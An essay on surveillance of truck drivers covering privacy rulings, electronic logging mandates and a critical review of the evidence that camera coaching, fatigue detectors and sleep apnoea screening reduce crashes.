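Long-haul drivers live in their trucks for days or weeks at a time. They sleep, eat and phone their families there, so a camera in the cab can record far more of a person's life than one in an office. Ron Henrie, an owner-operator with 30 years' experience, told Overdrive that he would accept a camera facing him once the people behind desks let him put one in their bedrooms. He already uses a camera that faces the road, but he would refuse one facing him even if it blurred his face and lowered his insurance bill.

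A driver for Trimac, a large haulage company, complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada about a device that filmed the road and recorded sound in the cab whenever the truck was on, even if the driver was off duty. The device saved 12-second clips when it detected risky driving, and about 150 employees had access to the portal that held them. The Office's *Investigation into Trimac's use of an audio and video surveillance device* (2022) describes the cab as a temporary home and the sleeping area as, in effect, a bedroom. The Office found the off-duty recording disproportionate but accepted recording during work or driving. Trimac changed the software so that the microphone switches off when the driver sets the parking brake.

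Drivers who go home at night have a weaker version of the same complaint. Quebec's privacy regulator examined a company whose system filmed continuously inside delivery vehicles and kept filming for up to 20 minutes after the engine stopped, when drivers might be taking a break. The regulator decided that footage from a few seconds before and after an accident would be enough, according to Blakes' *Quebec privacy regulator publishes decision on video surveillance in delivery vehicles*.

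American opponents of cameras can quote Judge Hamilton (2016), who ruled against OOIDA in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation*. The association had argued that the logs were not automatic enough because drivers still entered some of their work by hand. Hamilton replied that a fully automatic device might need constant video or sensors on the driver's body, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". But Hamilton was interpreting a statute about logs. The opinion does not restrict cameras that private carriers choose to install, and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government.

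The court allowed officers to inspect logs without a warrant because trucking is a "pervasively regulated" industry. American Affairs calls this reasoning circular because it uses existing regulation to justify more. That criticism is a little unfair, since the court also relied on the danger trucks pose to the public.

That danger is the best reply to the comparison with a home. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so the driver's actions at the wheel affect everyone nearby. What the driver does in the bunk affects almost nobody else, so the objection is strong against recording rest and private conversation. It is much weaker against a camera that runs only while the truck is moving, though that limit would not satisfy Henrie.

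### Deciding when to stop

Drivers also object that a clock does not measure tiredness. With a paper log, a driver who felt sleepy at two in the afternoon could nap for two hours, drive later into the evening and adjust the log. With an electronic log, the nap usually uses up part of the 14-hour day, so the driver who stops when tired loses paid miles. Levy reports in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that 78% of drivers in one industry survey said they had felt more pressure since the mandate to drive when they thought it better to stop, though the sample was not representative.

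Dispatchers can use the same record to overrule a driver. Ari Waldman's review of *Data Driven* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes an exchange from the book. Managers messaged a sleeping trucker for 90 minutes, pointing out that there were legal hours left. When the driver answered that a bad storm made driving impossible, a manager replied that the Weather Channel showed only a small shower. This might be illegal. Hamilton read the ban on harassment as covering a carrier that uses the log to push a driver into dangerous weather, although the driver would have to complain and show that the danger was real.

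Levy adds that monitoring insults experienced drivers and that some quit over it. Many said it made them feel like criminals or children. Drivers crash more in their first year, so monitoring could make roads more dangerous if enough veterans left and novices replaced them. But the evidence that veterans are leaving for this reason comes mostly from interviews. A proposal in the House of Representatives to count drivers who quit because of the logs died in committee in 2018, according to American Affairs.

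Drivers' own judgement did not reliably prevent tired driving before the mandate. Braver and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,249 long-haul drivers. About three-quarters admitted regularly breaking the hours rules, and nearly one in five said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous month. Levy would probably answer that these drivers knew they were tired but could not afford to stop. If so, giving drivers more discretion would protect the public only after pay and schedules had improved.

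The rigidity also comes more from the hours rules than from the device, and regulators can relax the rules and still keep the logs. The FMCSA is preparing trials for 2027 in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock or split their rest differently, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026).

### Surveillance interoperability

Companies can use data collected for safety for other purposes. Trimac first told its drivers that the recording system was meant to protect them, and took about two years to state clearly in writing that it could also use the recordings to discipline them. According to American Affairs' account of Levy's book, the vendor Omnitracs sold software that searched drivers' working-hours data for signs that they were about to quit.

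Levy calls the wider pattern "surveillance interoperability". Governments, employers and other companies want different things from the data, but each one's monitoring makes the others' easier. Levy compares the mandate to a law requiring every worker to carry a phone that makes calls. Since nearly every phone on sale also has a camera and tracks location, the law would in practice require a smartphone. Similarly, the logging devices that carriers have to buy are usually sold as part of larger fleet-management systems. Recording speed and braking then costs little extra, and insurers or firms that sell parking spaces may want the results.

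Levy describes four layers:

| Layer | How it supports the others | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | One system handles both the legal log and the employer's performance data | Documented in the products on sale |
| Legal | The mandate gives carriers a reason to buy, and regulators assumed in some of their cost estimates that many would buy fuller systems | Documented, according to Levy |
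| Economic | Extra monitoring is cheap once the device is in the truck, and large carriers gain most from it | Plausible, but nobody knows how much monitoring the mandate caused |
| Cultural | Police, employer and insurer all enter a job that people chose for its independence | Supported by interviews, with effects that are hard to measure |

The economic link is the most important and the least certain. Large carriers tracked their trucks long before the mandate. In the American Affairs essay, a trucker remembers typing messages into a satellite unit in his father's truck in 1993. Logging devices also don't always come with cameras. In Overdrive's survey of 377 drivers and owner-operators, only 1% of owner-operators said their business used a driver-facing camera, although the mandate covers most long-haul trucks. Whether an employer wants the data seems to matter at least as much as whether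 the truck has the device. A better test would be to compare carriers that already had electronic recorders with similar carriers that bought them only because of the law, and see which added more monitoring afterwards.

There is less evidence that the government gains much from commercial monitoring. According to Hamilton, the FMCSA does not store the log data itself and has told officers to use the logs only to enforce the hours rules. Levy told FreightWaves that the mandate itself was perhaps "fairly limited in scope".

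Other parts of the argument are predictions. Levy expects that monitoring for legal compliance may come to support employers' surveillance in finance and agriculture too, and calls truckers the "canary in the coal mine". Levy may be right, but evidence from trucking cannot show what will happen in other industries.

Footage can also clear a driver. Overdrive reports that it did so for Donna Benson after a car sideswiped her truck and the car's driver blamed her. But Benson and her husband had used a camera before their carrier required one, and she could choose to show the police her video. A driver whose employer holds the recording cannot be sure of having that choice.

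Levy suggests separating the legally required logs from commercial monitoring. People who take a middle view argue more generally that strict limits on what carriers record, who sees it and how they use it can address these objections while keeping the safety benefits.

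## Whether cameras and coaching make drivers safer

In field studies, when supervisors coach drivers using video of their own driving, the cameras tend to record risky behaviour less often. It is much less certain that the drivers crash less, because hardly any independent research has counted crashes. Proposals to limit monitoring while keeping its safety benefits therefore assume benefits that the evidence only partly supports.

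### Two carriers and no control group

Many of the figures in circulation go back to *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), which reports a trial that Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech ran for the federal regulator, FMCSA. DriveCam, a vendor now called Lytx, put cameras in 50 trucks at each of two carriers. Carrier A hauled dry goods long distances, and Carrier B delivered drinks and paper locally. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded but drivers got no feedback. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed whenever the camera saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers.

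Recorded events fell by 38.1% among the 36 drivers who completed the trial at Carrier A, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles, and by 52.2% among the 41 drivers who completed it at Carrier B, from 4.0 to 1.9. The p-values, which give the probability of a fall at least this large if the underlying rate had not changed, were 0.046 and 0.03. Both come from one-sided tests, which are used to detect only a fall. The more common two-sided test would roughly double them, and neither fall would then be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

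Most of the improvement came from drivers wearing seat belts more often. The published counts imply that events with an unbelted driver fell from 0.72 to 0.29 per 10,000 miles at Carrier A, which is more than half of the total fall there. Following too closely, which is more likely to cause a crash than driving unbelted is, barely changed at that carrier. At Carrier B, events with an unbelted driver fell from 3.0 to 0.5 per 10,000 miles, while close following rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

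Drivers at Carrier B also covered the camera that faced them. This happened in 2 recordings before coaching began and in 276 afterwards. With the lens covered, DriveCam's reviewers could not see a phone or an unfastened belt. At the earlier rate, Carrier B's drivers would have had about 246 events in the coaching period, and the reviewers counted 117. The whole improvement would therefore disappear if 129 of the 276 blocked recordings hid risky behaviour that nobody counted. Hickman and Hanowski concede that the sabotage "casts some doubt on the results". (Faulty recorders at Carrier A had the opposite effect. They missed some events before coaching began, so the improvement there may have been larger than it looks.)

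The trial is also weak evidence that coaching caused the improvement. Only 1 of the 14 drivers at Carrier B who answered a questionnaire after a coaching session said the manager had shown them the video. Most of the feedback there went to all drivers, such as a reminder to wear seat belts. At Carrier A, events fell by 42.4% among the 13 drivers who reviewed a video with a manager and by 34.1% among the other 23, which is a small difference for such small groups.

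Neither carrier had a control group, so anything else that changed over those four months could have contributed. Events can fall substantially even among drivers who get no feedback, as Pradhan, Lin and colleagues found in *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety*, a study of a long-haul carrier that introduced video monitoring in stages. After four weeks, 116 drivers began to receive warning lights and coaching, while the cameras kept recording another 114 who got no feedback. Over the next 30 weeks of data, events per 1,000 miles fell by 70% among the drivers who got feedback, from 0.92 to 0.28, and by 31% among those who didn't, from 0.74 to 0.51.

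A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the program's effect at 70%. If the coached drivers had improved only as much as the others, their rate would have been about 0.64, so the feedback seems to have cut it by a further 57%, which is still a large effect. But the carrier did not assign drivers at random, and Volvo, which makes trucks, funded the research and employed one of the researchers.

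### The NIOSH study

Bell and colleagues provide the best evidence on coaching. Their study for NIOSH ran from April 2012 to July 2014 and covered 315 vehicles at 20 sites in 12 states. An oil and gas company ran 13 of the sites, and a trucking company ran the other seven. Only the oil and gas sites were randomly assigned to the study's three groups. One group got warning lights alone and then coaching plus lights, and another got the same feedback in the opposite order. The control group had cameras but no lights or coaching. No driver got individual feedback in the opening and closing phases. Throughout the study, every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' overall record, which probably reduced the differences between groups.

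The table gives the share of reviewed clips that showed serious risky driving (a severity grade of 3 or 4) or an unfastened belt.

| Sites and phase | Serious risky driving | Unfastened belt |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback sites, before | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Feedback sites, lights alone (before any coaching) | 7.5% | 19.4% |
| Feedback sites, coaching plus lights | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Feedback sites, after feedback ended | 4.8% | 14.9% |
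| Control sites, before | 12.6% | 31.2% |
| Control sites, middle two phases | 9.8% | 40.1% |
| Control sites, closing phase | 10.6% | 25.3% |

Bell and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which divide one set of odds by another. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10% chance means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Here the ratio compares how much two groups improved, and a ratio of 1 means they improved equally. For coaching plus lights against the control group it was 0.52, so the odds of a serious clip were about half what they would have been if the coached sites had followed the control group's trend. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.33 to 0.82.

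Coaching plus lights also beat lights alone, with an odds ratio of 0.61 (0.43 to 0.86). For lights alone against the control group, the ratio was 0.86 (0.51 to 1.43). That interval includes 1, so the lights may have helped, done nothing or made things slightly worse. The lights responded to harsh manoeuvres, so they could hardly have taught anyone to wear a seat belt. (Alarms that track the driver's eyes work differently.)

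The published counts suggest that coaching had a smaller effect than the odds ratio of 0.52 indicates. At the feedback sites, the odds of a serious clip fell from 0.117 before the program to 0.064 during coaching, a ratio of 0.54. At the control sites they fell from 0.144 to 0.109, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.72.

The statistical model may weight the sites differently, which could explain some of the gap. But 0.52 is also the square of 0.72, which is the result you would get by adding the improvements of the two feedback groups instead of averaging them. Squaring also gives values close to the published odds ratios for seat belts during coaching (0.18) and for serious driving after feedback ended (0.27). Bell and colleagues do not describe such a step, so this is a guess. If it is right, the odds ratio for coaching is about 0.72, with an interval of roughly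 0.57 to 0.91. Coaching would still have beaten the control group, but by less. About 6 clips in 100 showed serious risky driving, and about 8 would have without coaching.

Serious risky driving stayed low at the feedback sites after the coaching stopped. It is unclear whether the improvement in seat belt use lasted, compared with the control group (0.57, interval 0.16 to 2.00).

The control vehicles also had cameras, so the study tested the effect of lights and coaching, not of the camera itself. A truck without a camera produces no clips, so measuring the effect of a camera's presence requires other data, such as crashes, insurance claims or traffic violations. Andrew Miller of Virginia Tech told Claims Journal that monitoring systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" and that behaviour changed once drivers faced some accountability. Greyhound's largely unused recordings are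 consistent with his account.

It is unclear how soon coaching must follow an event. Supervisors in the NIOSH study aimed to meet drivers in the same week, but sites varied from coaching 52% of drivers with serious clips at least once to coaching all of them. In Hickman and Hanowski's trial, coaching came an average of 5.8 days after the event at Carrier A and 10.1 days at Carrier B. Events fell more at Carrier B, but the covered cameras and lack of real coaching there make the comparison useless as evidence about timing. A carrier would have to vary the delay at random to settle the question.

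### Driving softer

Bell and colleagues describe how drivers tend to "drive softer". This can distort event counts, although gentler driving may also prevent some crashes.

Suppose a driver triggers 100 clips a month and is holding a phone in 10 of them. If the driver learns to brake gently and triggers only 40 clips, with a phone in 4, the count of phone events falls by 60% even though the driver uses the phone as much as before. Hickman and Hanowski counted every event above a set threshold, so this effect could account for part of their 38% and 52% reductions.

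The NIOSH researchers dealt with part of the problem. Besides keeping the trigger fixed, they had the system pick one clip per vehicle per day at random, and they measured the share of these clips that showed risky driving. In the example above, that share is 10% both before and after the driver learns to brake gently.

If drivers really do brake hard half as often, this method does not count the improvement, because having fewer clips does not by itself change the share that show risk. The remaining clips may also differ from those that are no longer recorded. If a driver learns to brake gently except when distracted by a phone, the share of clips showing a phone could rise even while phone use falls.

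### Whether fewer events mean fewer crashes

Researchers count events rather than crashes mainly because crashes are rare. The cameras in Hickman and Hanowski's study recorded seven collisions in 2.24 million miles, three in the four weeks before coaching and four in the 13 weeks of coaching. The collision rate per mile fell by about two-thirds. But even if the risk per mile had not changed, there was about a 15% chance that three or more of the seven collisions would have happened in the first four weeks.

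At that overall rate, a truck has one collision every 320,000 miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in collisions, a trial would need roughly 1,100 trucks with coaching and 1,100 without, each driving 100,000 miles. Detecting the same fall in serious crashes, which are rarer, would require many more trucks. Bell and colleagues, whose vendor also gave them no grades for collisions, left collisions out and recommended that later research look at liability and injury claims over longer periods.

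In a pilot with 37 short-haul vehicles, crash costs were 86% lower in the three years after cameras and coaching began than in the three years before. But the pilot had no control group, changes in mileage were not reported, and one very expensive crash can account for most of such a total.

Events are a good substitute for crashes only if a program that reduces events also reduces crashes. Events that involve only an unfastened belt plainly fail this test. Other behaviour does predict crashes. Hickman and Hanowski cite a 2005 ATRI study of 540,750 truck drivers, in which convictions for offences such as an erratic lane change or failing to yield were strongly associated with later crashes. But a conviction is different from a camera event, and a behaviour can predict crashes without causing them. If impatient drivers both brake hard and crash more, teaching them to brake gently may leave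 them just as impatient and just as likely to crash.

*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) concerns hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on particular stretches of road, but evidence about roads does not establish how safe an individual driver is. If many vehicles brake hard at a dangerous junction, a driver who passes through it every day will collect more hard-braking events than an equally careful driver who does not.

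One widely reported estimate assumes that events and crashes fall by the same percentage. AAA (2017) announced that video monitoring of trucks could prevent as many as 63,000 crashes, 17,733 injuries and 293 deaths a year in the United States. Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues (2017) calculated these figures in the AAA Foundation's cost-benefit study, *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*. They found only two empirical studies of video monitoring in large trucks, and the second was a model that applied Hickman and Hanowski's results to national crash records.

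For their upper estimate, they assumed that cameras would prevent 52.2% of all crashes that involved an error by the truck driver, because events fell by that share at Carrier B. This gives 63,000 fewer crashes a year. Their lower estimate assumes that cameras prevent 20% of these crashes, or about 24,000 a year. The fall at Carrier B was largely a fall in unbelted driving among 41 drivers, and the lens was covered in many of the company's recordings.

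The model, which Heavy Duty Trucking describes as vendor-sponsored, estimated 801 lives saved a year, including those in bus crashes. That is almost three times the AAA figure, although both estimates depend on the same trial of 77 drivers.

Cameras could be worth their cost even if they prevent far fewer crashes than this. Camden and colleagues estimate that, at average equipment prices, the benefits of equipping all trucks would be 1.73 times the costs if cameras prevented 20% of the relevant crashes. Because the benefits are proportional to the crashes prevented, they would equal the costs at about 12%. This break-even point rises to about 19% if each life saved is valued at $5.3 million instead of $9.4 million. A true effect of that size is plausible, but the field studies do not establish it.

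### What vendors' figures leave out

The crash reductions that vendors publish are often very large. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that fleets using Samsara's road- and driver-facing cameras cut their crash rates by 37% in six months and 73% in 30 months.

The fleets with cameras were not compared with similar fleets that had no cameras over the same 30 months. If crash rates in those other fleets had fallen by 40%, the fleets with cameras would have ended up with rates 55% lower than theirs, but only 10% lower if the other fleets' rates had fallen by 70%.

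Crash rates could fall for reasons other than the cameras. A fleet may buy automatic emergency braking at the same time, or hire more experienced drivers. Companies are also likely to buy cameras after a bad year. Suppose a fleet averages 10 crashes a year, has 15 by bad luck, and then installs cameras. If it returns to 10 the next year, crashes will have fallen by a third even if the cameras did nothing. Fleets that found the cameras useless may also have cancelled before the 30 months were up. The speeding figures are a little odd too, since speeding had fallen by only 4% at six months, when the crash rate was already down 37%.

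Case studies on vendors' websites are weaker evidence still, because a vendor has little reason to publish one about a customer whose crashes increased. Camden and colleagues found eight case studies, including one in which a petroleum haulier reported 80% fewer at-fault crashes in the first year after putting DriveCam in 100 tankers.

Vendors can also pick the best number from independent research. Del Lisk, a vice president at Lytx, told Heavy Duty Trucking that Hickman and Hanowski's trial had cut severe events by 75.5%. That figure covers only the 13 drivers at Carrier A who watched a video with a manager, and it was not statistically significant. Among all the drivers analyzed, severe events fell by 59.1% at Carrier A and 44.4% at Carrier B. Neither drop was statistically significant, and Carrier A had only 16 severe events during the trial.

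### The 2026 camera study

The study that ATRI opened in June 2026 could fill some of these gaps. ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) asks carriers for their total mileage and number of fatal, injury and tow-away crashes in the last full year before they had any driver-facing cameras, and in a year when at least 98% of their trucks had them. ATRI also plans a separate survey of carriers without cameras, which might supply the comparison that vendors leave out.

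The form also asks for data on alerts, including those for speeding and hard braking. If enough carriers have reliable alert data from before they installed cameras, ATRI could check whether those with the largest falls in alerts also had the largest falls in crashes. That would be much better than assuming that alerts can be used as a substitute for crashes. The form also asks whether carriers use footage for coaching or for discipline, so ATRI may be able to compare the two uses.

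Another useful figure is the number of crashes that the FMCSA judged the truck driver could not have prevented. Coaching should have little effect on these, so if they fell as much as other crashes, something other than coaching probably caused the decline. This check is imperfect because carriers with video can more easily show that a crash was not preventable, which could raise the number after they install cameras.

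The carriers are volunteers, and those whose crashes fell may be more willing to take part. Carriers also choose whether to install cameras, so those with cameras may differ in other ways from those without. ATRI asks when carriers adopted emergency braking, speed limiters and other safety equipment, but its form has no questions about changes in pay, hiring or routes. Carriers had until 24 July 2026 to send their data, according to *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* (Lockridge, 2026). ATRI's online publications list, whose latest entry is from September 2026, includes the form but no results.

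## Whether fatigue sensors and health screening prevent crashes

A driver who is falling asleep needs a warning within seconds, whereas a supervisor can talk to a driver about tailgating several days later. In several field studies of fatigue detectors, drivers whose cabs had working alarms seemed less drowsy or closed their eyes at the wheel less often, but none of the studies showed that these drivers crashed less. Sleep apnoea screening has better crash data, but only from a single carrier, and it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from treatment and how much from dangerous drivers leaving.

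### From an eyelid to an alarm

Guardian, made by the Australian company Seeing Machines, is among the better-studied detectors. In an earlier version, described by Fitzharris and colleagues (2017), a dashboard camera took 60 images a second while two infrared lamps lit the driver's face. Infrared light works at night and passes through most sunglasses, although some lenses block it and some frames hide the eyelids. Software measured the eyelids' opening and shape, the pupil and the head's position. A program trained on more than 500 drowsy drivers then distinguished sleepiness from movements that resemble it.

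When the classifier detects fatigue, a voice or tone sounds and the seat vibrates for four seconds. The system also sends a clip to the vendor's operations centre, where a trained reviewer watches three seconds of video and checks the truck's speed and location. An event counts as verified only if the driver's eyes stayed closed for at least 1.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a truck travels about 42 metres in that time. The alarm sounds before the review, so the driver hears false alarms too. At the company's request, the centre also reports verified events to a dispatcher, who can suggest a break or send another driver.

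Other detectors use PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are at least 80% closed, not counting blinks. PERCLOS tracks sleepiness well in experiments, according to the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016), but early detectors for trucks worked poorly in sunlight and could register a glance at the mirror as closed eyes.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous drowsiness is rare. Suppose a fleet drives for 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, and its drivers are dangerously drowsy in 60 of those minutes. A detector that catches 90% of the drowsy minutes and wrongly flags only 1% of the others will raise 54 true alarms and about 599 false ones. The National Academies warn that frequent false alarms annoy drivers and make them less likely to respond to later alarms. Researchers have not settled where to set the threshold.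 The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), which uses data from 61 normally rested drivers, had yet to establish valid and reliable standards as of July 2026.

### One Australian fleet, 2011 to 2015

Seeing Machines says in *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) that Guardian has been "proven to reduce fatigue-related driver events by more than 90%". That figure is based on research by Fitzharris and colleagues, who analysed data from a large Australian freight company. In the first period, the detector recorded events without warning anyone. In the second, it sounded alarms in the cab. In the third, the vendor also told the freight company about each verified event.

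| Period | Trips with a verified event | Events per 1,000 driving hours | Reduction, adjusted for hours driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 3.74% | 56 | – |
| Alarms in the cab | 1.3% | 17.87 | 66.2% |
| Alarms, and company told | 0.18% | 1.3 | 94.4% |

The statistical uncertainty is small. The 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 72% for alarms alone and about 93% to 95% for alarms plus company feedback. Drivers also went longer before their first event.

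These intervals do not account for differences between the periods other than the warnings. The data cover 342 trucks and 79.8 million kilometres, but only 16 trucks were in the first period, so every reduction depends on how drowsy the drivers of those 16 trucks were. The published rates imply that these trucks averaged about 38 km/h, compared with about 73 km/h over the whole study, which suggests they did different work. Fitzharris and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these 16 trucks and found reductions of 68.8% and 97%. This controls for differences between trucks, but the data did not identify the drivers. If a few very sleepy people drove those trucks in the first period and later left, events would have fallen even without the alarms.

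The study also had no parallel control group. The company already had speed controls, driver education and health plans, and could use the new data to change its rosters and counsel individual drivers. Any other improvement it made during those years would count towards the 94.4%. A carrier with weaker management might benefit less from the same equipment. The study had no data on crashes, near-crashes or drifting out of lane.

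Seeing Machines paid for the research through a contract with Monash University, and one of the researchers, Mike Lenné, had become a senior scientist at the company in 2014. The company's own reviewers decided which events counted. They must have known when a truck was in the third period, because that was when they had to report events to the freight company. Fitzharris and colleagues think any bias was small, since the reviewers followed set rules, customers could watch the footage, and a missed event could expose Seeing Machines to legal liability.

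It is unclear why telling the company made such a difference. Dispatchers may have taken tired drivers off the road or given them better shifts, but the researchers did not know what the dispatchers did. Drivers who dreaded the phone call may also have slept more, or learned to avoid setting off the detector. *Eyes on Fatigue* (Wishart, 2022) describes a pilot at 11 organisations in Queensland where drivers learned the thresholds for alerts and some resigned. If the sleepiest drivers resign, a fleet's event count falls even if the remaining drivers are no better rested.

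### Trials with a comparison group

Australia's motoring clubs paid for a randomised trial that avoids some of these problems. According to the Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles*, researchers from three institutions tested Guardian and a second eye-tracking system, Optalert, with drivers from a telephone company, a haulage firm and a chicken producer. They compared driving with and without the alarms.

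*The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), a summary by the motoring club NRMA, reports that Guardian's alarms were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Optalert's alarms cut critical drowsiness events by more than half and harsh braking by a similar amount. Guardian's 55% reduction is close to the 66% that Fitzharris and colleagues found for alarms alone, which makes it more believable that alarms roughly halve fatigue events. The trial compared alarms with no alarms, so it does not confirm the much larger reduction that followed when the vendor also notified the company.

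The fall in hard braking is useful evidence because a driver cannot produce it by fooling an eyelid camera. But hard braking is only a rough guide to crash risk, and NRMA reports no crash results, driver numbers or margins of error.

The same research program tested devices on a closed track and found large differences between them. Drivers were 27 times more likely to have a near-crash in the five minutes after a Guardian alarm. A system built into Subaru cars detected about 10% of severe lapses and had a false alarm rate of 33%. CardioWheel, which measures the heartbeat through the steering wheel, never sounded a fatigue alarm because it lost too much data when drivers moved their hands.

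An older American test had less encouraging results. *Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra et al., 2009) analysed 2.4 million miles of driving by 102 truckers, comparing test and control groups that were not fully randomised. Drivers who received warnings had lower PERCLOS scores but not significantly fewer crashes, near-crashes or lesser conflicts, and wrist monitors showed no change in their sleep. The device was a prototype from the early 2000s that gave many false alerts and could not reliably find the eyes of the one driver who tested it with glasses. The lack of a significant safety effect is therefore only weak evidence against modern detectors.

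*Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (FMCSA, 2016) describes a later federal test of "driver monitoring" that did not cover fatigue. The device had no camera and tracked speed, seat belts and harsh manoeuvres on 20 trucks. In the first two weeks of warnings, speeding violations fell by 37% and seat belt violations by 56%. The rate of crashes, near-crashes and similar events did not fall significantly, and speeding returned almost to its old level as managers stopped coaching. Eye closures might likewise fall sharply without a fall in crashes.

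Evidence from buses is thinner. *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety, mentions a camera system that its developers tried on 23 bus drivers, but the trial tested detection, not crash prevention. Optalert's *Drowsiness Mini-Series* reports that accidents fell 84% over four years at one customer's site, but there was no comparison site.

### Waking the driver or ending the trip

An alarm can wake a driver but cannot make up for lost sleep. In Fully Loaded's *Toll claims fatigue technology success*, the freight company Toll, which tried the Seeing Machines system, called the alert "jarring and unpleasant" and said it shocks a tired driver awake. The risk over the next hour depends on whether the driver stops. In the American test, Blanco and colleagues found that drivers often responded to an alert by phoning someone or rolling down a window. Some of the Australian drivers responded better,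 taking more naps when they had Optalert's alarms.

Rumble strips, the grooves that make a noise when a vehicle drifts out of its lane, provide some crash data on waking drowsy drivers. The National Academies cite an estimate from Maine that the strips cut fatigue-related run-off-road crashes on rural freeways by 58%. They also cite a Connecticut study in which such crashes rose on some stretches without strips, compared with stretches of the same route that had them. Drivers may have relied on the strips to keep them awake and kept driving until they reached a stretch without them. Fatigue alarms could encourage the same habit, although an alarm is present for the whole journey.

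The best argument for alerting the company as well as the driver is that a dispatcher can cancel the rest of the trip. A carrier could test whether this works by randomly assigning some trucks to alarms alone and others to alarms plus a call, then recording how far drivers continue after a verified event.

Testing drivers before they leave avoids having to stop them mid-trip. The Australian researchers used a three-minute reaction test on a tablet. Drivers who failed it had about nine more lane deviations on their next drive, and up to 24 more near-crashes, according to NRMA. These results come from the track, where researchers can let an exhausted person drive. They show that the test can identify sleepy drivers, but a carrier would prevent crashes only if it kept those drivers off the road.

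### Sleep apnoea at Schneider

Sleep apnoea can leave people sleepy even after a full night in bed. *Nonadherence with Employer-Mandated Sleep Apnea Treatment* (Burks, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 17% and 28% of American commercial drivers probably have it, most of them undiagnosed. The paper examines the first large compulsory sleep apnoea program in American trucking, which the carrier Schneider began rolling out in 2006.

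Schneider gave its drivers a questionnaire and sent some of those at high risk to a sleep laboratory overnight. Drivers whose breathing stopped or weakened at least five times an hour received a machine that keeps the airway open with pressurised air. They had to use it to keep their jobs, and the machine transmitted a record of its use. The company dismissed drivers who struggled with the treatment only after staff had tried to help them, sometimes for months.

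Burks and colleagues matched each driver who had a sleep test with one whose questionnaire suggested a low risk of apnoea, and who had the same experience when hired and had been in the job equally long. Matching on experience and time in the job matters because new drivers crash more and companies dismiss many of those who do, so the drivers who remain are safer than average. The researchers counted crashes that the company judged preventable and that killed someone, sent someone for medical treatment or left a vehicle needing a tow.

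| Group | Drivers | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk controls | 2,016 | 236 | 33 | 0.014 |
| Tested, no apnoea | 403 | 43 | 8 | 0.019 |
| Apnoea, full treatment | 682 | 84 | 12 | 0.014 |
| Apnoea, partial treatment | 571 | 76 | 16 | 0.021 |
| Apnoea, no treatment | 360 | 13 | 9 | 0.070 |

"Full treatment" means using the machine for an average of at least four hours a night on at least 70% of nights. Drivers who never used it crashed about five times as often as their controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 10.6. The interval is wide because the untreated group had only nine crashes. After the researchers adjusted for age, type of work and other differences, the ratio was 3.8. When they included crashes that the driver could not have prevented, it was 2.2.

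Drivers chose whether to use the machine, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of treatment. A driver who ignores a medical instruction that the job depends on may also ignore speed limits. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. On average, the fully treated drivers had the most severe apnoea, so the untreated drivers did not start with a worse condition. Research on private motorists also indicates that treatment lowers the crash risk from apnoea, which makes a real effect likely at Schneider too.

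The timing of crashes may also have distorted the result. Drivers were about 30 times more likely to lose their jobs in a given week if they had had a serious preventable crash that week or the week before. A driver who crashed and lost the job within days of diagnosis might never have switched the machine on, and so would count as untreated. Comparing all 1,613 drivers with apnoea to the controls avoids this problem. The drivers with apnoea had 37 crashes in about 172 million miles, roughly 1.5 times the controls' rate, a difference that could be due to chance. But most of them received some treatment, so the comparison does not show how dangerous untreated apnoea is.

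The program probably made Schneider's own fleet safer, whichever explanation is right, because most of the untreated drivers left. Only 17.2% of them still worked there at the end of the study, compared with 68.8% of controls. The benefit to the public is less certain. If the roughly 300 who left each drove 100,000 miles a year for other carriers and kept crashing at the same rate, they would have about 21 serious preventable crashes a year, compared with about four for the same number of controls.

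### Wearables and health programs

Wrist-worn devices can estimate fatigue from sleep before a shift or from heart rate during it. The review *Sleep, time, and space* describes a study in which Mollicone and colleagues entered such sleep data from 106 American truck drivers into a mathematical model of fatigue. Each extra point on the model's scale was associated with 7.8% more hard braking. At the 95th percentile of fatigue across driving hours, a driver would brake hard about two-thirds more often than at the median. Sleep records therefore give some indication of how people will drive, but collecting them means monitoring drivers at home or in the bunk.

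Wolkow, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of heart rate-based drowsiness monitoring on adverse driving events*, gave 25 heavy-vehicle drivers in Malaysia a wristband that monitored their heart rate. It stayed silent for four weeks, then gave drowsiness alerts for 12. Harsh braking fell by about half once the alerts began, and drivers said they felt less sleepy. Yet in the silent phase, the device had detected only 6.25% of harsh driving events.

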